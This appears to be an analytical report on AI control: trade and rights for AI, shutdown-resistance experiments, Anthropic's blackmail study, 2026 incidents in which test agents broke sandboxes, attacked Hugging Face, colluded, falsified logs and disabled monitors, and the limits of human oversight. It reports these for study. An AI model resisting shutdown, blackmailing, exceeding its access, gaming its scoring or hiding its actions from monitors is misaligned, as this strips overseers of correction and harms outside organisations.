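Even with trade, conflict remains possible, because an AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking first, and so do people who expect the AI to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would help here too, by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

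### How long trade would keep the peace

The figure of 1,667 trades depends on both sides valuing distant trades as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discounting is slight. If each trade counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. This is 30,000 when $\delta$ is 0.9999 but only 3,000 when $\delta$ is 0.999, in which case no number of trades would be worth as much as a successful attack. Larger gains from each trade would help, but both sides would still have to expect a long future together. They might not if AI systems were improving so fast that people expected to lose any later fight.

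The argument also depends on people having something to sell, and here Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers while it does something more valuable.

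But Alice can't copy herself. If she could run a second Alice for $100 an hour, the copy could do her tax return for $50, and Betty would have to charge less than that to get the work. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with no limits on its labour would not need to trade with people.

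A peaceful settlement can also be bad for people. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and the AI and humanity would have equal chances of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would accept any division that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but people would get at most 28%. Such a settlement might prevent extinction but leave humanity permanently disempowered.

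### Whether rights would speed the loss of control

An AI that can own property can save money to buy computers, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein call this a serious concern, but argue that even a very powerful AI would lose more than it gained by attacking, because it would destroy resources and trading partners. They would still refuse AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities wholly private. Courts could also stop enforcing an AI's contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous to people. Salib and Goldstein think a ban on building such systems might be wise if it were feasible, but expect politics and rivalry between countries to obstruct it.

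These are substantial constraints, but the proposal is hard to combine with an off switch. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI needs a right to sue, because if a company may destroy it at will, the company's offers are more like threats than bargains. But people need an off switch most when they suspect that something has gone wrong and can't yet prove it, which is when a court would be most likely to hesitate. Granting the rights early gives up some control over systems that people could still have corrected, but if people wait until a system can resist, it may not believe the offer. Kulveit and colleagues' argument adds to the worry, since machines with their own money could lobby for more rights.

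Bryson rejects the comparison with companies. She would give full rights and obligations only to those who can understand and follow the law and are unique and vulnerable, which covers most people and many companies but not shell companies. The law can do little to deter someone with nothing to lose. Salib and Goldstein could answer that an AI with property has something to lose, which is partly why they want AIs to own property. That seems right for fines, but an AI with hidden copies of itself would have much less to fear from any other penalty.

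### If machines have interests

Others object to human-favouring rules because machines might be able to suffer, a possibility that Salib and Goldstein's case doesn't depend on. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, for example, argue that there will soon be a real chance that some AI systems are conscious, and that people ought to take those systems' interests into account. If they are right, deleting a system because a better one is available could wrong it.

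Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or only having goals, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Denying protection to machines that can suffer might lead to suffering on an enormous scale, while protecting machines that feel nothing might leave people unable to stop a dangerous one. Salib and Goldstein think this uncertainty favours their approach, because people can observe how a machine behaves without knowing what it feels. They add that a machine with its own money and choices could look after its own welfare, and that people have rarely granted rights out of kindness when doing so required sacrifice, as factory farming shows.

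Bryson argues that people should avoid the problem by building only machines to which they owe nothing, for instance by backing up each system so that no copy is irreplaceable. Backups address the loss of a system but not any suffering while it runs, and the proposal assumes that developers would know if they had built something that can suffer.

The objection also applies to some constraints much more than to others. A cap on an agent's payments seems to wrong it no more than a spending limit wrongs an employee. Deleting a system might wrong it, but a company could instead shut it down and keep a copy in case it later turned out to have interests. Training a machine to want whatever its owners want is harder to judge. The machine would never feel frustrated by its limits, but the training is troubling for that same reason if the machine has interests of its own.

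## Do autonomous systems stay within the limits set for them?

Most of the remedies considered so far, from payment caps to off switches, work only if machines stay within their limits or people can keep them there. AI agents often stay within their limits, but in experiments and real incidents they have also broken limits that they evidently understood. They seem most likely to break a limit when it stops them from finishing a task. There is much weaker evidence that they have aims of their own.

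### Palisade's shutdown test

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

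The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced this to 2%.

Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence of what machines would do in a catastrophe, partly because they come from a single task and partly because one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, accounts for most of the persistent resistance. The first reason is a good one, but the second is less reassuring, because the other twelve models' compliance doesn't protect a company that uses Grok 4, and one dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

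### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions simply didn't make clear which one mattered more. A model told to solve a set of problems and also accept shutdown can't do both if the shutdown comes before it finishes. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes their similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's, since they counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

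| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearest instructions also ended all resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs. In 89% of the cases where Gemini was told to comply and didn't do so at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

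In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They took this sensitivity to wording as further evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but accepted that the models might have a weak one.

Ambiguity explains the 7% well but the 84% less well. Someone who has to finish a report and knows to leave if the fire alarm rings wouldn't normally disconnect the alarm to get the report done. The DeepMind researchers also didn't test Grok 4, the model whose behaviour most needs explaining. Even 1,000 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could mean 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

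In the discussion below DeepMind's post, a critic argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that trying to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and is enough to explain the results.

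The reply seems right about these experiments, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is a small-scale example of what Russell predicted.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a more disturbing experiment in the same year. It gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

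*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's account of its study. Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to commit harmful acts, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have led to someone's death. It attributed these acts to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. At the time, it knew of no cases outside experiments.

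Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain blackmail, because an ordinary office task is hard to read as permission for it. But a provider could meet the standard of "at least some willingness" if one of its models misbehaved once. The researchers also invented the emails, and a model that finds an affair and a shutdown deadline in the same inbox might identify the scenario as a possible test, as Gemini did. The study shows that models can choose seriously harmful ways round an obstacle, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would do so in a real office.

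### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved real systems and grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the full ability of its models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

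According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI clearly instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also put up technical barriers to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

The agents ignored the instructions and got past the barriers. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says in its own technical report, also from August, that the agents took four private collections of Hugging Face's code, along with login details and some internal data.

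Many of the agents had a task that was probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents had already worked out the hidden codes another way, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted them. But the agents had read about the test and wrongly concluded that there was a second check on how they got each code. They attacked another company largely to learn how to fool that check.

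METR used AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest, going by their written reasoning. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scoring, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted passwords or computing resources that the agents could share.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents nevertheless recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Because they understood the limit, ambiguity is a much less convincing excuse here than it is for the shutdown test.

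Some agents wrecked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Several of these believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but their behaviour is still hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive. This isn't very reassuring, because Thornley's ideal agent, which has no preference about when it stops, could have joined the attack too.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false entries, all small and easy to spot, in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. Where METR could identify a purpose, the entries were meant to deceive the automatic scoring rather than people.

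These findings have unusual limitations. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the dates they could cover. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and their remit didn't cover whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

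### How training may have encouraged it

OpenAI's report suggests that the tendency came from training that rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time on a site that had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

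Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a September essay in which Bengio proposed much the same explanation. If the scoring program doesn't detect that an agent has cheated, the agent still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

On this account, the agents had learned a general habit of getting round obstacles, much as another agent learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. This explanation would support the claim that training can produce unintended behaviour, but it doesn't require the agents to have had any plan beyond the test.

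### How people regained control

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline but resumed the tests two days later.

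The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Early the next day many of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of those still running noted that their passwords no longer worked and decided to wait.

People regained control, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the attack, a week after the victim had ended it. By then, agents had also gained extensive access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI shut down the research model and related models over the following days, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

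OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that using the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with the benefit of hindsight.

A hundredfold reduction would also help less than it seems if agents can share what they learn. It would leave seven attackers instead of 700, but in July hundreds of agents used a discovery that a single other agent had made.

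### Tests that people had set up wrongly

In some other cases the barrier was missing. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their incidents to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during such tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's supervision was evidently poor at the time, since the first of these tests took place about three months before the disclosure.

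Meta said an outside testing firm, Irregular, had given its model internet access by mistake. The model then broke into another company's systems and changed them. Meta stressed that the model had not escaped from its test environment.

A wrong setting explains how a model could reach a real company, but it doesn't fully explain why the model attacked. In a security test, the model's job is to break into systems, and it may have mistaken the company for part of the test. If so, these incidents are weaker evidence of a willingness to break limits than the July attack is. They still show that a limit on access depends on people setting it up correctly.

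*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This is one of the few counts that include the runs in which nothing went wrong. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The rate applies only to tests like these, because breaking into a system is less likely to help an agent with routine work such as booking meetings.

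### Incidents since October

An incident in October, like the July attack, involved an impossible task and great persistence. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian report based on the security news site BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked agents for the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but it didn't tell them to attack anything.

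About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problems. After the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. When Epoch AI blocked direct access, they looked for other ways in. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

It is hard to blame the model alone, because it was instructed never to give up, and such an order pushes an agent towards methods it hasn't yet tried. But companies want persistent agents, and a manager who writes "keep going until it's done" doesn't usually mean "by any method".

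Also in October, an agent took customer records from an internal sales tool at the software company WorkOS. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher came forward to say the agent had escaped from an isolated security test. WorkOS noticed the unusual activity on 30 October, five days after the agent first got in, and closed public access to the tool.

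### Whether the agents want anything beyond the task

Agents with goals of their own might pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, or carry on after a task was over. The July agents showed little sign of this, because nearly everything they did served the test.

In one of four June incidents that OpenAI published in October, an agent that knew it could not use the web went through outside services instead, according to Financiarul. It kept developing this method after finding another way to answer its question, and even after finishing the task. A desire to complete the task can't explain why it continued after finishing. The habit that OpenAI described could explain it, if training had rewarded this kind of exploration often enough for it to continue without a purpose. The agent may instead have had an independent goal, but a single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

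Two other cases involve the systems that monitor agents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that on 3 October an OpenAI agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. The agent seems to have taken the instruction far too literally. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying some code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. The denial is harder to explain as excessive obedience, though the agent may have misreported its work by mistake.

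OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The distinction matters because clearer instructions might fix an agent that takes them too literally, but an agent that tended to avoid monitoring could weaken people's ability to discover every other problem.

### From broken limits to catastrophe

These incidents are good evidence of dangerous behaviour, the first link that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, and some evidence that such behaviour can have serious effects and spread. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. But Hugging Face could still lock the agents out and OpenAI could still switch them off, so the July attack doesn't support the claim that intervention would fail. The attack also didn't threaten anything essential to a society.

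It is also unclear how far the evidence applies to ordinary use. Many of the incidents happened in security tests, where developers had asked models to attack software and had sometimes removed safeguards. Incident reports also leave out runs in which agents stayed within their limits. On the other hand, OpenAI discovered three of the four June incidents only in August or September, so its published list, which had reached 19 cases, is probably incomplete.

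One of the July investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That worry is reasonable if future agents get better at hiding what they do. The July agents wrote openly about cheating in the reasoning that investigators later read, and one wondered whether anybody was recording it.

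## Can people supervise systems that are faster and more capable than they are?

OpenAI's staff received an early warning before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue. A warning is useful only if someone understands it in time and can stop the machine. Research on older forms of automation suggests that people are bad at this, and recent experiments with AI agents mostly support that finding. People seem to do better when they have fewer decisions to make and more time for each, but the experiments used faults that a competent person could recognise, and supervising a machine more capable than its supervisor is likely to be harder.

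### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in, so they are least prepared when stepping in matters most.

Before the furniture maker bought its agent, for example, the finance manager paid every invoice herself, so she knew the suppliers and noticed odd prices. Three years later she sees only the invoices the agent can't handle. These are the hardest, and she is out of practice. She may also have stopped paying attention, because the agent is nearly always right. When she looks at a payment, she may accept it without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias.

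AI adds to these difficulties. In *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a 2023 special issue of *Ergonomics*, Mica Endsley argues that AI systems are hard to understand, and that their hidden limits and biases can distort people's own decisions. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) explains that this happens because people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and then look for information that bears on it, so their second opinion isn't independent. A manager who wrote down her own view before seeing the agent's would avoid some of this, but the agent would save her less time.

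Of the three problems, skill loss has the weakest evidence with AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but this doesn't establish that using the model makes them worse at writing without it. The evidence for declining attention and automation bias is better, and most of it comes from programmers supervising coding agents.

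### The death in Tempe

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver nominally supervised the car from behind the wheel and was meant to take over if something went wrong.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) lists ways such systems fail, based on 48 public reports on the crash. One is "invisible automation", in which the people in charge don't get enough information or warning about what the machine is doing. Another is a cascade of linked failures that leaves few opportunities to intervene.

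A driver supervising an automated car can have little time to intervene. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 17 metres a second. If the driver needs one second to look up and understand the danger, and another to start braking, the car travels 33 metres before it begins to slow down. A driver whose car has handled everything for hours may need longer.

HFES would therefore require developers to show that operators can notice a failure and take over safely in the time available, even when their attention is low and other tasks distract them. A test with alert volunteers who expect a failure would not be enough.

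In the special issue of Ergonomics, Chu and Liu reviewed the research on driving automation and concluded that it can't support the way courts and accident investigators use the idea of "complacency" to blame drivers in such cases. Researchers lack valid measures of complacency, and short laboratory experiments can't show what happens to drivers over a long period. If most people would lose concentration in the same situation, replacing the driver with another person wouldn't make the car much safer.

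### Rules that assume a capable overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, drawing partly on a critique by the policy researcher Ben Green, point out that rules requiring human oversight describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically can do it. A company might then comply without providing meaningful human control, by appointing someone who has no chance of catching the system's errors.

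Adding a person also doesn't reliably improve the result. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites the analysis as a warning about poorly designed oversight.

The finding suggests that people often fail to tell when to trust the machine and when to overrule it. It doesn't mean that AI makes people worse, since the better of the two may have been the AI. It is also about average performance, while the main reason to supervise a dangerous system is to prevent a rare disaster.

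### Approving almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't capture problems that users missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much.

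Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. They rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans, so they seem to think harder about a plan than about each step. The high approval rate could also mean that most actions were safe. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

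The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with declining attention.

Using both checks together would have helped very little here. The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check allowed, so the two together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. If the testers had caught the commands the check missed at the same rate as they caught commands overall, they would have blocked about 16 of them instead of six, so people and software apparently tended to miss the same commands.

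Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own files. Catch rates also don't measure how often a check blocks harmless commands. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to make the study good evidence that a long series of approval requests protects people poorly.

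### Checking and still missing the fault

Inattention is only part of the problem. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, they planted a fault in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not reveal. They told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases.

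Many of these checks couldn't have found the fault. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example revealed nothing. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant.

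Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers take similar shortcuts outside the laboratory, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after code that had visibly failed. When one correct piece of code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint. If the pattern holds up, a machine that rarely fails will be especially hard to supervise.

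Better explanations may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. People in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

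### When the agent knows more than the person

Dissanayake and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of what happens when an agent is more skilled than its supervisor. Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact percentages are unreliable, though one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more faults.

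People can still notice things that machines miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. The agents often found problems in code and records, while the person often questioned whether the results made scientific sense.

All these studies depend on somebody knowing which answers were wrong, which becomes much harder if a machine is better than every available expert. Gemma Read doubts that conventional displays would let people control a superintelligent system. That is difficult to test for the same reason, but the results so far give little reason to reject it.

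### Review across a whole company

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. They counted pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to shared code.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled compared with early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company closed most of the gap with software:

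| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects programmers' expectations of how AI will change code review. One programmer quoted in the paper thought human review would become "performative" if code were produced faster than people could review it.

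Yet the share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise. Automated review may have been a good substitute for human review, or human reviewers may never have caught many problems. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture service failures or code that is hard to maintain, and a security flaw could go unnoticed for years. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that less human review is safe.

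### A thousand actions a day

Suppose the furniture maker's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the finance manager needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take her 8.3 hours, more than a normal working day. The agent might also finish all 1,000 in ten minutes. Unless it had to wait for her approval, most of them would take effect long before she checked them.

She could check a random tenth of the actions, or require her approval only for irreversible ones. Her workload under the second option depends on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a separate audit in which an AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. The table combines these two figures, although they come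 from different agents and both rely on AI ratings.

| Policy | Actions checked | Time | Share of unsafe actions she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 100% |
| Check a random tenth | 100 | 50 minutes | 10% |
| Approve irreversible actions only | 8 | 4 minutes | about 75% |

Random checks are good at finding common mistakes. If an agent gets the tax wrong on 20 of its 1,000 daily actions, a random tenth of those actions will include at least one of the mistakes on nearly nine days in ten. But a single disastrous payment has a 90% chance of going unchecked, and if the supervisor checks afterwards, the money will already be gone.

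Having the manager approve only irreversible actions looks much better, as long as she catches the unsafe ones she sees. Someone who checks everything but catches only 13.6% of unsafe actions, like Anthropic's testers, would do no better than someone who sees 75% of the unsafe actions and catches 18% of those. With eight decisions a day, the manager could spend ten minutes on each, so she could plausibly catch a larger share.

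This policy still misses about a quarter of unsafe actions. People can in principle undo the missed actions, but they have to notice them first. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Somebody also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent at a financial firm that exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. Nobody can undo a leak, but a rule that covered only deletions and payments would have allowed the export.

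### Holding automation back or slowing it down

Because people supervise partly automated tasks badly, some researchers would avoid partial automation. In the special issue of Ergonomics, Young and Stanton recommend holding back a technology until it can take over a task completely. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle, and argue that either a person or a machine should control a task, because anything in between causes problems. Stanton's advice to introduce AGI in small, reversible steps is consistent with this principle if each step hands over a whole task.

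To apply the principle, people need a reliable way to tell when a machine is ready. HFES would let machines operate independently only after tests show that they are at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people in realistic conditions, including dangerous ones. Such testing is feasible for a self-driving taxi, whose developers can count crashes. It is much harder for an agent that does thousands of different jobs, and a machine that behaved well only during tests would pass. If people then handed over control completely, no one would be left who might notice the machine misbehaving. The principle therefore suits narrow, well-understood tasks better than systems that might be misaligned.

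Slowing the machine keeps a person involved and gives her time to react. If the finance manager has two hours a day for checking and spends 30 seconds on each action, the agent can take 240 actions a day that need her approval. But she would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers were doing very badly by then. Slower operation therefore also requires fewer decisions or people who take turns. The company must also be willing to accept the lost output while its rivals run faster.

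Having time to intervene helps people little if the system does not respond when they do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts 42 failed interventions at lower levels of autonomy, and in 25 of them the agent continued after the user objected. Even a slow agent therefore needs a stop control that works without its cooperation, and a safe state to stop in.

### Using AI to check AI

Automated checks have an advantage over people because they can keep up with faster systems. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check also blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Relying on tired people instead would be hard to justify when such a check is available.

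However, the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the commands can reach, so automated checks work best alongside firm limits on access.

The checker also has to fail in different ways from the agent. METR couldn't be sure of this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, to study the July attack. A company could use a checker from another developer, although models trained on similar data may still miss the same things. It could also regularly insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, and measure how many the checker catches. But people would have to choose these tests, and a more capable machine might do something harmful that they hadn't imagined.

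### Keeping people able to take over

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to protect the skills and attention of the people who supervise agents. They suggest rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the work itself. Developers would have to add pauses at important points and displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing.

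Practice with known faults seems promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the experiment. It is also unclear how long the improvement would last in a job where faults are rare, so a company would probably have to keep planting them.

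All this costs money even when nothing goes wrong. The furniture maker would have to let its manager pay some invoices herself every week, although the agent could do it faster, and would have to keep enough staff to cover for her. A company that treats this as waste will tend to cut it after a few years without problems, when people's skills have already begun to fade.

Practice can preserve people's ability to manage without the machine, though it can't teach them to judge work that is beyond any human expert. A finance manager who can run payments by hand for a month can switch off an agent on suspicion alone, when she might otherwise have to leave it running until she has proof.

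## Will governments and companies impose the limits?

A furniture maker that pays people to check its agent may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Several writers expect this kind of competition to push people out of the process, even where everyone involved would rather keep them. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Companies did slow down even though it hurt them somewhat, but they decided when to start again, and most of the new rules call for reports or audits and leave companies free to give machines more authority.

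### Why companies would stop checking

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern explains part of the pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Repeatedly speeding up one step of a process helps less each time, because the other steps take up a growing share of the total time.

Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to plan the furniture maker's weekly order of materials, and a buyer takes 10 minutes to check the plan. Skipping her check would cut the job from 60 minutes to 50. If a better agent needs only 5 minutes to plan the order, skipping her check would cut the job from 15 minutes to 5. The company would then have a much stronger reason to leave her out.

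Relying on human decisions is most limiting where speed matters most. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Human overseers can also be in short supply, and Gwern describes the US Air Force struggling to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones.

Eventually, keeping a person involved may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, human players once improved the team's play a lot by choosing between the program's suggested moves. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

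Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than systems that only answer questions, because agents can choose what data to learn from and what to try next. This claim is less certain, since language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text. But a system like the proposed Scientist AI could be as intelligent as an agent and still lose customers, because most people would rather have a flight booked for them than get good advice on booking it.

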